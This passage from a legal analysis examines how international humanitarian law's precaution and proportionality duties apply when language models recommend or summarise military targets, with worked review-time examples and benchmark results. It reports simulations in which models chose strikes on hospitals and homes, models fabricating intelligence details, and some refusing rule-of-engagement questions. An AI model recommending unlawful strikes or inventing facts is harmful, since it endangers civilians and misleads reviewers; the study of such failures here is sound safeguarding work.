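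The duty of constant care can therefore apply to the engineer who sets the threshold and to the wartime analyst whose list is not yet tied to a strike. Its demands on them are less clear. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, whom Jensen quotes, argue that armed forces must design and rely on driverless military vehicles with civilian safety in mind, so that a supply truck does not run people over and a drone that loses its link does not crash into a house. For a language model, the equivalent would include testing it on the local dialect before analysts depend on its translations, and keeping dates and expressions of doubt in its summaries of reports.

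The *Tallinn Manual* interprets "constant" to mean that the duty continues throughout an operation. If that is right, testing on delivery is not enough for a model that changes every few weeks. Yet Klonowska warns that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately, and that small changes to the code can have large consequences. Her thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), argues that this continual modifying and retraining shapes legal norms as well as software. Because the duty of constant care is so open-ended, a unit may come to regard whatever testing its schedule permits as the care that the law requires.

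Because the duty of constant care is open-ended, it is also a weak substitute for the specific precautions. It lists no steps, so a state accused of a careless update can reply that its later checks satisfied the duty. It doesn't fill the gap before a war either, since a company that designs a model in peacetime is not conducting military operations. Any legal check at that stage has to come from the weapons review, if that review covers such software.

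Advice can also change what existing duties require of the person who receives it. Yéelen Marie Geairon, an independent legal researcher, argues this about civilian infrastructure in *Deciding under algorithms*, using the example of an electrical substation that supplies both a military site and a city. A commander without modelling software knows only in general terms that a blackout would affect hospitals and water pumps. A simulation can estimate how long the power will be off and which hospitals will lose it. A commander who has seen that estimate can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Geairon concludes that the tools create no new obligations but raise the diligence expected under the old ones. The tools can also hide harm, as when a model has no data on the improvised repairs or informal supply routes that a neighbourhood depends on.

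### Does the rule require a human to judge?

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. The analysis must establish that the target is military and weigh the expected harm to civilians. If a machine can do this at least as well as a person, the attacker has complied. Jensen is writing about autonomous weapons, but his argument is easier to accept for advice, where a person still makes the final decision. He notes that states have never agreed that the law requires human control over the selection of targets. He also quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if a human is not the one applying it.

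The ICRC disagrees, holding that the rules require context-specific judgements from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that the design and use of decision-support systems must enable combatants to make them. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy writes that experts widely assume IHL requires a human decision-maker, though the law rarely makes this explicit. She identifies "those who plan or decide" as one of the few phrases that evidently implies one. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, in a more practical objection that Jensen reproduces, argues that the rules use vague terms, perhaps deliberately, while a system that learns from examples needs precise labels. Nobody can correctly label a set of attacks "excessive" or "not excessive" if reasonable commanders would disagree about them.

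The two camps agree that people owe the duty, but disagree about how much of the work those people must do themselves. Jensen answers the charge that machines escape accountability by saying that commanders and others in the chain remain responsible. His position is stronger on matters of fact, because armed forces have long relied on instruments and on each other. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks through bad weather without seeing the target. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and done no legal analysis, and depends on a targeting cell, its lawyer and the aircraft's computer, but nobody thinks that alone makes the attack unlawful.

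Proportionality is different because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Even Sari and Evans, who accept that people may delegate legal determinations to machines, would require the commander to understand, review and accept the system's exact factual and legal reasoning, unless the commander had reason to place absolute confidence in the system.

Suppose a commander approves a model's list of sixty targets without reading it. The table shows where the two views would differ on the duty to verify.

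| Before the approval | If the law requires a sound analysis | If the law requires human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked every target properly | Lawful, if the commander had good reason to rely on them | Lawful, for the same reason |
| Nobody checked the targets, but rigorous testing showed that the system verifies reliably in these conditions | Possibly lawful, if the commander also took account of other available information | Unlawful, because no person judged the targets |
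| Nobody checked the targets, and the commander had no good grounds to trust the system | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Sari and Evans come close to the view in the middle column. They allow commanders to rely on the work of those who developed, tested and reviewed the software instead of testing it personally. But a capable system is not enough for them, because the commander must also consider any other information reasonably available, and a commander who has not opened the list can hardly compare it with that information. In the situation in the bottom row, they regard approval as "no better than flipping a coin". Such approval breaches the duty to verify and may also make the attack indiscriminate. By contrast, a commander who had proper grounds for relying on the system has complied even if the strike kills civilians whom nobody expected to be there.

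Requiring human review would not prevent every mistake. Greipl doubts that officers are rational and in full control of their tools. Her example is software that looks for threats in the way people walk and flags a civilian with a disability as a threat. An officer who shares the assumptions built into the software about how harmless people move will probably not notice the mistake, however long the review.

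### Three hard cases

Even a model that only summarises reports can mislead a planner about who is at a target. If its summary omits the only report of families sheltering in a warehouse, a planner who reads nothing else will believe that the building is empty at night. The presence of civilians bears on both verification and proportionality. Article 57(2) covers the planner's reliance on the summary once it is used to plan a strike. If the same summary goes into a general briefing and no attack follows, only the duty of constant care applies. That duty would concern the decision to put the model into service and whether users can reach the original reports.

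A model that ranks targets a human has already vetted raises a smaller problem, because changing the order does not alter the finding that each site is a military objective. The order can still affect civilians. If two fuel depots have similar military value, but one is in open country and the other is beside a block of flats, Article 57(3) says the attacker should choose the one in open country. If the model places the other depot first because it holds slightly more fuel, and there are aircraft for only one strike, the ranking in practice determines which depot is hit. Jensen accepts that this kind of choice inherently requires judgment, and that a machine would have to be capable of making it correctly. The officer who sets the ranking criteria is therefore planning in the sense of Article 57, even though someone else vetted the targets. Ranking can also move a depot that an analyst vetted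 in March to the top of the list in June, without anyone having looked at it since.

In 2025, Wolf found few concrete signs that states meant to use AI to decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, but the Guardian's account of Palantir's software suggests that AI may now help to assess the legality of individual strikes. If a model drafts the legal justification for a strike before the decision and the commander relies on it, the draft is part of the decision, and the commander needs a sound basis for its legal conclusions as well as its facts. If a clerk has the model write the justification after the commander has properly considered the strike, the text is a record and has no bearing on whether the attacker took precautions.

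The dangerous case lies between these, when an officer who has more or less settled on a target asks the model to explain why striking it would be lawful. The request assumes that the strike is lawful, so the model will produce a fluent memo whether or not the strike is proportionate. This fails even on Jensen's view that a machine may carry out the proportionality analysis, because nobody has asked the machine to do it. A lawyer who checks only the memo's citations before signing it has not done the analysis either. Someone still has to estimate the harm to civilians, weigh it against the expected military advantage, and be willing to conclude that the strike should not go ahead.

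## What "everything feasible" demands when a model recommends a target

Article 57 requires planners to "do everything feasible" to verify a target, whether an analyst or a model proposed it. The treaty does not define "feasible", but the word's meaning largely determines how closely people must check a model's recommendations and how much checking they may give up for speed.

### The meaning of "feasible"

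Under the usual definition, precautions are feasible if they are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition appears in the United Kingdom's statement on ratifying Additional Protocol I and in Article 3(10) of the Amended Mines Protocol, a treaty on landmines and booby traps. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, calls it generally accepted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023), published in Articles of War by West Point's Lieber Institute.

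The United States is a party to the mines treaty, so the treaty's definition binds it when its forces use mines or booby traps. For other attacks its duty comes from custom, and the Pentagon adopts the same definition in its Law of War Manual, the legal guidance for US forces. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) records an objection by two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, that the Pentagon understates the duty by writing "feasible precautions" instead of "all feasible precautions". A planner with time to check a nomination's date, its sources and a fresh image might take the shorter phrase as permission to check only the date.

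This duty differs from most rules of IHL because military considerations count. Wolf argues that a state can decline a precaution if the military disadvantage is too great, provided the attack still meets the basic rules of distinction and proportionality. Military disadvantage cannot, by contrast, excuse a deliberate attack on civilians. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. He counts the civilians it would spare as a benefit. The disadvantages include slower operations, extra staff, more danger to the attacker's own troops and a lower chance of hitting the target.

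Suppose a better method would halve a system's false positives (people or objects wrongly marked as targets) but delay the system's use. If 20 in every 100 nominations are wrong, the method prevents ten mistakes per 100 nominations. If only one in 100 is wrong, it prevents one mistake per 200. A commander might have to accept the delay for the less accurate system but not for the more accurate one. Nobody can make this comparison without first measuring the error rate, so measurement is a precaution needed to judge whether others are required.

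Wolf's test goes further than the accepted definition, which requires attackers to consider both humanitarian and military factors but doesn't specify how to weigh them. He adds that the burdens and benefits need not balance in the way proportionality requires. Two careful commanders could therefore disagree about whether an extra hour of checking was feasible, and both act lawfully.

### How much doubt the law allows

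Some doubt usually remains after all feasible checks. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I provides that anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian", while under Article 52(3) a building such as a house or school is presumed not to be in military use. Two West Point law professors, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, write in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) that the drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" for people. They did so partly to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, and partly because delegates wanted a rule that soldiers could understand.

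The presumption for objects covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Nasu and Watts read this category as excluding means of transport and communication facilities. On that reading, if a model nominates a school and a telephone exchange, only the school benefits from the presumption, but planners must still verify both.

States that accept these articles as treaty law disagree about how much doubt protects a target. The United Kingdom applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". In Norway's military manual, the acceptable degree of doubt depends on the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out. A non-binding expert manual on air and missile warfare avoids the word "presumption". For an ordinarily civilian object, it requires reasonable grounds to believe that the object "has become and remains a military objective". Because of the word "remains",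 evidence that a site once qualified is not enough, which matters for software that draws on old records.

In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual, which had previously denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The revised text requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, though she noted that the manual does not necessarily express the views of the whole US government. Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether customary law contains the presumption, while Boothby thinks the rule on objects reflects custom. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's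 Law of War*, found the revisions significant but confusing to implement.

The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". A commander must honestly believe that the target is a military objective and use professional judgment in reaching that belief. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. A commander who meets these conditions and takes feasible precautions may attack despite some doubt, but never on "mere speculation". In the manual's example, a man of military age is not a target on the basis of his age and sex alone.

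Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also reject a single threshold of certainty. If they are right, a score alone cannot settle whether an attack is lawful. Suppose a score of 90 means that nine out of ten people with that score belong to an armed group. The tenth is a civilian, so a commander who sees the score cannot claim to have no doubt. The same score might be enough to justify attacking a gunman firing from a ridge, where waiting could get people killed, but too low to justify attacking a man asleep in a block of flats. A fixed minimum score can still be sensible policy, because it prevents a hurried unit from lowering its standards, but it becomes a legal problem when reviewers treat every score above it as proof.

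### Checks before the software goes into service

Some of the most effective precautions are taken before the software nominates anyone or anything. Wolf particularly stresses the choice of features that a system uses to classify people or objects. Some features are themselves the legal reason for an attack, as when a camera shows someone carrying munitions for an armed group. Others are proxies, which only tend to accompany that reason. A uniform is a proxy for membership in the enemy's forces, which is what makes soldiers lawful targets, and in many wars it is a very reliable one. Reports on Israel's Lavender mention much weaker proxies, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

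A system can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90% chance of being a lawful target, and someone who shows nine has a 75% or 80% chance, depending on which feature is missing. In another, a perfect match is correct 99 times in 100, but only half of the actual targets match perfectly, so a commander who insists on a perfect match gives up the other half. The commander may weigh that military loss when setting the threshold.

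Developers and intelligence staff can get the numbers for this decision by running the system on past cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. For a language model, they also need to count omissions, such as a dropped date, a missing no-strike entry, or a "possibly" left out of a summary. Wolf warns that if a system's false positive rate is extremely high and its human operators do not correct the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which no military advantage can justify.

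The test data must resemble conditions where the force will use the system. Wolf describes training data in which most of the targets belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of hostility. If it does, and the force moves to a region where the civilians belong to the first group, the software will flag many of them as targets. Testers who reused the original data would not discover this problem.

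Some of the data will come from companies. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask who is responsible for the accuracy of a private firm's satellite data, and whether commanders can be expected to know how to question it. A commander in battle probably can't. But the officials who buy the data can require the firm to supply the date of each image and sensor calibration records. Boothby's provisional view is that the duty of good faith extends to those who procure, test, develop and install systems that respond to threats at digital speed. Applied to targeting software, that duty would bind people whom the phrase "plan or decide upon an attack" may not cover.

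Testing is not always feasible, because a war can begin before representative data exist. That does not by itself permit a force to rely on an untested tool. In Wolf's scheme, the choice of method is itself a precaution, so a commander may have to use human analysts instead, or let the model search records but not nominate targets.

### Checks on each recommendation

Wolf sees two ways for a reviewer to catch a running system's mistakes. The reviewer can look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems plausible, or add a fact that the software did not use. Plausibility is hard to judge when a score combines hundreds of features, because nobody can rebuild the calculation in the time available.

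Additional facts help only if they distinguish civilians from targets. The check reported for Lavender was whether the person was male. This catches a mistake if the software has flagged a woman, but every civilian man passes it.

The Pentagon manual's examples of feasible precautions are more demanding. They include reviewing the reliability of the supporting information, checking the location against no-strike lists, and getting a new aerial view of the target. Staff should also reconsider previously approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives. Four checks of this kind matter most for a language model's output.

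A reviewer should look for the date on which someone last observed the site, which may be much earlier than the date on the record. For example, a clerk may have edited the entry last week even though the newest photograph supporting it is six years old. If the model's reply gives only the edit date, the reviewer has to open the entry to look for the observation date.

Each factual claim also needs a source that the reviewer can open. If the model writes that a warehouse "stores drone parts", the reviewer should be able to find the supporting intercept or image and see whether the original analyst was sure. A link alone is not enough, because a model can cite a real report for a claim that the report does not support. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (2025) addresses the related issue of what decision-makers should understand about intelligence analysis when they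 identify military objectives, assess proportionality and choose precautions.

Corroboration has to come from an independent source. Three reports that repeat the same informant count as one source, but a model that summarises them together can make them look like three. A new image, or a second informant with no connection to the first, would be independent.

Finally, reviewers need enough time for these checks. They seldom control their own workload, so the commander who sets the pace is responsible for this precaution.

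No treaty specifies when each measure stops being feasible. The limits in this table apply the accepted definition to typical situations.

| Measure | Who can take it | When it may stop being feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model on local data | Developers and intelligence staff | No representative data exist, or the force comes under attack before testing is complete |
| Set the score threshold | The commander, with technical and legal advice | A higher threshold would miss so many real targets that the military cost outweighs the civilians spared |
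| Check when someone last observed the site | The analyst, helped by software that displays the date | Rarely for a planned target; sometimes when troops are under fire |
| Trace claims to their sources | An analyst with access to the original reports | The target poses an immediate threat, or the sources are too secret to share with the reviewer |
| Obtain independent corroboration | Staff who assign drones, satellites and other sources | No sensor can reach the site, or the target will escape before new information arrives |
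| Allot review time | The commander who sets the number of strikes | Delay would lose an important target or expose troops to serious danger |

Reviewers also need safeguards against their own biases, including automation bias. The Pentagon's manual treats practices that reduce cognitive bias, such as training and red-teaming (having colleagues argue against a conclusion), as precautions beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees. He thinks that if a force knows that bias leads to misidentified targets and that certain practices reduce it, using those practices is part of the duty to take feasible precautions. His argument is persuasive for planned strikes, where an officer can easily be assigned to argue against a nomination, and it gets stronger as experiments show which practices work.

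### A day with 1,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a model recommends 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and 20 review teams work around the clock without breaks. Together the teams have 28,800 minutes, or about 29 minutes for each recommendation.

Suppose that 2% of the entries, or 20, are stale, meaning that the site was once a military objective but no longer is. One might describe a barracks that has since become a clinic. If reviewers catch 90% of the stale entries, two reach the strike list. If they catch 50%, ten do. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the reviewers.

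Better review may also reject valid targets. Suppose that to catch 90% of the stale entries, the teams have to be so cautious that they also reject 5% of the 980 valid targets. Compared with a lax review that rejects no valid targets, the commander avoids eight mistaken strikes but gives up 49 lawful ones, at least for that day. Many of the 49 targets could return to the list after another check, so the lawful strikes would often only be delayed.

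A second set of teams could check everything the first set approved, but this would help less if both sets tend to miss the same entries.

| Stale entries left on the strike list | If reviewers catch 90% | If reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After one review | 2 | 10 |
| After a second review, with independent information and the same catch rate | 0.2 on average | 5 |
| After a second review that reads the same database | About 2 | About 10 |

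To see why the bottom row barely improves, suppose that ten of the 20 stale entries show an old observation date, and the other ten were copied into a new system that stamped them with the transfer date. Reviewers who check dates will reject the ten that look old and approve the rest. A second team that reads the same dates will too. It may notice something a tired colleague overlooked, but it can't discover that the barracks closed, because the database doesn't record it.

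Having the teams spend twice as long on the same entries, or asking another language model to check the first one's work against the same database, would not help either. But ten new photographs could reveal all ten of the remaining mistakes. So a commander who reports that two people checked every target tells us little about verification unless we also know what each of them looked at.

The average of 29 minutes can also be misleading. Suppose that 800 of the recommendations are radar sites and similar objects far from any homes, and that ten minutes is enough for each. This leaves 20,800 minutes for the other 200, or 104 minutes each. A team can work on other entries while it waits for a drone to photograph a site, so the wait takes up little of its time. A force that gives every nomination the same 29 minutes may be wasting time that it could have spent on the ones more dangerous to civilians.

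### Speed that the attacker chooses

The commander in this example could also limit approvals to 500 targets a day, giving the teams almost 58 minutes for each. Is a longer review "feasible" if the only obstacle is the commander's schedule?

Critics of fast targeting can argue that a force's self-imposed schedule should not limit which precautions count as feasible. The definition of feasible refers to the circumstances at the time, which most naturally means conditions an attacker has to face, such as bad weather or incoming fire. If a self-imposed schedule also counted, a force could escape its duties by hurrying, and the law would require less checking of each target as the force's software produced more of them.

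Defenders can reply that the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations and that speed often has military value. Destroying air defences in the first hours protects the crews who fly later. A missile launcher may move before a second photograph arrives, and an enemy who has seen the first strikes will hide what remains. Wolf includes delay among the military disadvantages of a precaution. In its press release for the 2023 revision, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon affirmed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of the information they have.

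The reply works for particular targets but not for a whole campaign. When a launcher is preparing to fire, a few minutes of delay could get people killed, and very brief checks may be all that is feasible. An ammunition plant can't move, and if bombing it a day later would put the attacker at little disadvantage, another day of checking is practically possible, however many other targets the commander wants to hit today. Boothby draws a similar contrast between troops already in contact with the enemy and deliberate targeting. An attacker who chooses when a war begins also has time to check the opening day's targets beforehand.

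Defenders have a stronger case if an air campaign depends on hitting 300 fixed sites at once, because any site left standing would warn or protect the others. Delaying one strike would then delay them all. The commander may take this delay into account, but has to weigh it against the mistakes that more checking would prevent across all 300 strikes. The argument also weakens after the first wave, when the surprise is gone.

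The Pentagon's manual refers to time and resources "reasonably available", and a commander in the field can't add analysts overnight. But the government that bought software to produce 1,000 nominations a day could have trained more people to check them, or limited the software's output to what its reviewers could handle. A shortage of reviewers that results from this choice excuses the state less than it excuses the officer on duty.

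Feasibility limits how much checking an attacker must do, but a lack of time never makes it lawful to attack without information indicating that the target is a military objective. If a team has two minutes to review an apartment building and the file contains only the model's score, the team must leave the building off the list.

Outsiders can rarely decide such cases soon after a strike, because they would need to know what the commander knew, what other checks were possible and the likely consequences of a delay. Trumbull (2026) warns in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after an attack kills civilians. Civilian deaths alone do not prove that an attacker skipped a feasible precaution. Records of review times, sources and rejected nominations, which software can keep automatically, would make such cases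 easier to decide.

### Whether a force must use a tool that reduces error

If attackers must do everything feasible, a force with a tool that prevents mistakes might be obliged to use it. Wolf's discussion of methods supports this. In his example, human classification produces fewer false positives than classification with AI, so choosing the human method is a possible precaution. But he adds that AI need not be less accurate. Where it is more accurate, choosing AI is a possible precaution for the same reason.

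The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that a commander must direct forces to "use available technical means" to identify targets properly. The committee had no power to make law, but its statement fits the ordinary meaning of "practically possible". Precautions that are feasible for a force with good sensors and software may be impossible for a force without them, so the same rule can require more of a richer army.

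The claim is strongest for tools that only look for mistakes. For example, a program might compare every nomination with the no-strike list and flag any site that nobody has photographed for a year. It would run in seconds, and an analyst could deal with a false alarm in a few minutes. If the force already has this program and tests show that it works, leaving it switched off would be hard to defend as lawful, at least for planned strikes. For a state not party to Additional Protocol I, the obligation would come from the customary duty to take feasible precautions.

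The case for tools that generate targets is much harder to make. Using invented figures again, suppose analysts without AI propose 100 targets a day and get 4% wrong, which makes four mistakes. If a model lets them propose 1,000 a day and get only 2% wrong, they make 20 mistakes, so the number of mistaken strikes rises fivefold even though the error rate has halved.

A supporter of the tool could answer that Article 57(2) applies to each attack, that the law sets no limit on the number of lawful attacks, and that each strike is now safer. This is a fair reading of the specific precautions, but it supports only a duty to use the model to check the 100 targets and gives no reason to add the other 900. The general duty of constant care covers operations as a whole, which is also a reason to consider the attacks together.

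The evidence must also match the claim. A tool that made fewer errors than analysts in a desert exercise may make more in a city. Tests must compare people using the tool with people working alone, because reviewers may become less careful when they have a machine to rely on. A commander may decline even a proven tool if it is needed elsewhere, if the enemy has compromised it, or if using it would reveal the force's position. These are military considerations, so any duty to use AI is as conditional as the duty to take any other precaution.

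### Model output in proportionality judgments

Proportionality applies once the attacker has concluded that the target is military and still expects the strike to harm civilians. Software can inform the proportionality judgment by estimating how many people are in a building at a given hour, how far a blast will reach, or how long a hospital will be without power. It can also recommend an answer by labelling a strike "acceptable" or placing it on a list of strikes that need no further approval.

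A label of "acceptable" combines a factual estimate of harm, which later events can prove wrong, with a judgment about how many deaths the military advantage is worth. The planner who accepts the label may not know who made that judgment, or whether they had this kind of target in mind.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that both kinds of tool can distort the commander's thinking. Dorsey sees them as the latest step in a long trend towards quantifying decisions that require legal and ethical judgment. Dorsey accepts that they can sometimes help to protect civilians. The danger is that a commander may mistake a precise figure for a sound decision, particularly when software produces many figures quickly.

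One of Dorsey's examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a policy limit on the number of civilian deaths a commander may accept without asking a superior. The United States sometimes set this limit at zero, and reportedly at 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. Such a limit can become an anchor, a starting figure that pulls later judgments towards it. If the limit is ten, a strike expected to kill eight civilians may seem routine, even though eight deaths would be excessive for a minor target.

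Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of the law of war, defends the limits by explaining that they were meant to send difficult decisions to a more senior officer, not to determine how much harm is lawful. A limit of zero is also stricter than the law, which allows some incidental harm. A commander who relies on intuition instead of a number can still be biased, because the last strike or a superior's impatience can anchor that intuition, and it leaves nothing for an investigator to examine.

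These replies show that a limit can be a useful administrative rule, but they don't address the concern about how people use it under pressure. Article 57 requires attackers to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm even when the expected harm is not excessive. Suppose a strike at noon would probably kill three people and the limit is five. If the building is empty at night and the target will still be there, the attacker should wait. A planner who checks only whether the expected deaths are below the limit has no reason to consider waiting.

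A single figure can also hide the worst outcomes. In another invented case, a model calculates an 80% chance that a strike will kill one civilian and a 20% chance that it will kill 15, because a family sometimes visits. The average is 3.8. If the screen shows "expected deaths: 4" beside a limit of five, the strike seems to be within the rules. A commander who saw both outcomes would know that checking whether the family is there matters more than further calculation, and a short observation might be enough to find out.

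A tool that informs commanders well would show the range of outcomes, what the estimate leaves out, and which missing fact would change it most. Models often leave out secondary explosions and the later effects of losing water or power. Staff can test the estimates by comparing them with what investigators find after each strike. If strikes with a forecast of four deaths regularly kill nine, a commander who knows this can no longer treat four deaths as the expected harm from the next strike with that forecast.

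## How language models and their human reviewers perform in tests

To decide which checks are worthwhile, a commander needs to know how often a language model proposes an unlawful target and how often its reviewers notice. Researchers have begun to measure how often models propose unlawful targets in simulations. Several experiments have also tested how people respond to a machine's advice about targets and casualties. But the researchers fixed that advice beforehand or generated it at random, so none of the participants was checking a language model's work.

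### Simulated targeting decisions

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models act for countries in a fictional military crisis. Each model went through 30 simulations of 14 turns, ten each in the Middle East, Eastern Europe and the South China Sea. The models chose from 30 actions, half of which were uses of force.

Drinkall counted strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and residential areas, and on dual-use targets, such as railways and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall also calculated average and worst-case civilian casualties from the estimates given for each of these strikes.

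| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini-2.5 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

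Every civilian strike in the table would be unlawful. The dual-use figures may include lawful strikes, because a power plant can be a lawful target. The models differed little on the dual-use measure.

The civilian strikes came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 made 27, all in five of its 30 simulations, and LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 across 20 simulations. For both models, simulations with any civilian strikes had about five on average. This clustering makes the fault easy to miss in testing. Three runs of Gemini-2.5 would have had a 58% chance of showing no civilian strikes, and ten runs would still have had a 16% chance.

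Across the three models, expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 to 27.7 as the simulations went on. Drinkall sees this as a warning about using models to plan over many turns. But the military advantage of a strike may also have grown as the crisis went on, and the simulation scored only the harm.

Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were attacks may have encouraged aggression. No officers played the same scenarios, so the results can't show whether the models did worse than people would have. The casualty figures are rough values based on a few historical cases, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths. Newer models have replaced all three models tested, and an armed force may adapt a model before using it. The simulations also left out human reviewers, who might have rejected every strike on a civilian target.

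### Knowing the rules and applying them

A model can answer questions about the law of war well and still choose unlawful targets. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for first with 95.4%, and the small model Mistral 7B came last with 81.1%. Despite its high score, GPT-4o struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

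The questions help explain the difference. One describes a target whose destruction would bring a "significant" military advantage and probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so the model never has to decide whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Another question, about the paperwork for a senior officer's financial disclosure, has nothing to do with targeting.

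Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused to answer questions about when troops may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety training. Johns and colleagues count these refusals as failures, and in an urgent situation they could be. For verification, though, a refusal is less dangerous than a wrong answer because the reviewer can see it.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on problems closer to those a military planner faces. It used 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, including ones with human shields, cultural sites and military objectives next to protected buildings. Names and places were removed, and experts in military law marked the legal constraints. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models designed for field hardware had violation rates of nearly 70%.

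Performance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed the models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, which lets a model run on a smaller computer. A commander can therefore infer little about a compressed copy in a vehicle from a good result for the full model in a data centre. Models committed considerably fewer violations when they set out their reasoning before answering. This takes some time, but it seems feasible for a planned strike.

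### Fabrication, unstable rankings and wording

None of these three benchmarks scored models on invented facts, although fabrication is one of the main risks when a model summarises intelligence. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, so it may fill a gap with a detail that fits. If a report describes guards and trucks at a warehouse, and similar reports usually mention weapons but this one does not, the summary may mention weapons anyway, and the invented detail will read just like the real ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods, not obvious failures.

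Rankings can be unstable because models usually choose each word with some randomness, and because the order of the entries in a request can affect the answer. Suppose a planner asks a model to rank the same twelve fuel depots 20 times, shuffling the entries each time. One depot is in the top three 19 times and another nine times. A planner who had asked only once might have seen both in the top three, and couldn't have known that the second was there partly by chance. Repeating the request takes little effort, but it only tests consistency and can't reveal a mistake in the database.

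The wording of a request can affect a model's recommendations even when it adds no information about the target. In Drinkall's simulations, Gemini-2.5 made 82% more dual-use strikes when the crisis was set in the Middle East than when it was set in the South China Sea, and 56% more when it was set in Eastern Europe. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were only ten simulations per region for each model. Civilian strikes showed no clear regional pattern. Drinkall did not test other changes in wording and recommends that researchers do so. An armed force would need to test the phrases its own planners use.

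### Automation bias, confirmation bias and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A planner who never looks for a clinic because the model's summary doesn't mention one makes an error of omission.

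Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, whether that evidence comes from a machine or a person. Trust in a system is justified when people rely on it about as much as its measured accuracy warrants.

If a model labels a building a command post but a new photograph shows families living there, an analyst who approves the strike because the model is usually right shows automation bias. An analyst who has suspected the building for weeks and seizes on the label shows confirmation bias, and would have welcomed an informant's tip just as much. If there were no photograph, and tests in that city had found such labels correct 99 times in 100, an analyst would have good grounds to believe the label, even if it turned out to be wrong. The law might still require another check. Hiding the label until the analyst has studied the photograph could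 help against automation bias but would do little for an analyst who was already convinced.

People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had rightly classed the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this. If so, more trust in the machine would have saved the passengers. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so confirmation bias may describe the mistake equally well. Training people merely to distrust software would not have prevented the mistake.

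### Experiments on people who receive advice

Two experiments from before 2025 are still the main reference points. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes one, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

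Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow an algorithm. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least about AI and 16% for those who knew most. Some switches were to the right answer, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Still, the result suggests that a short introductory course on AI might increase reliance on it instead of making people more careful.

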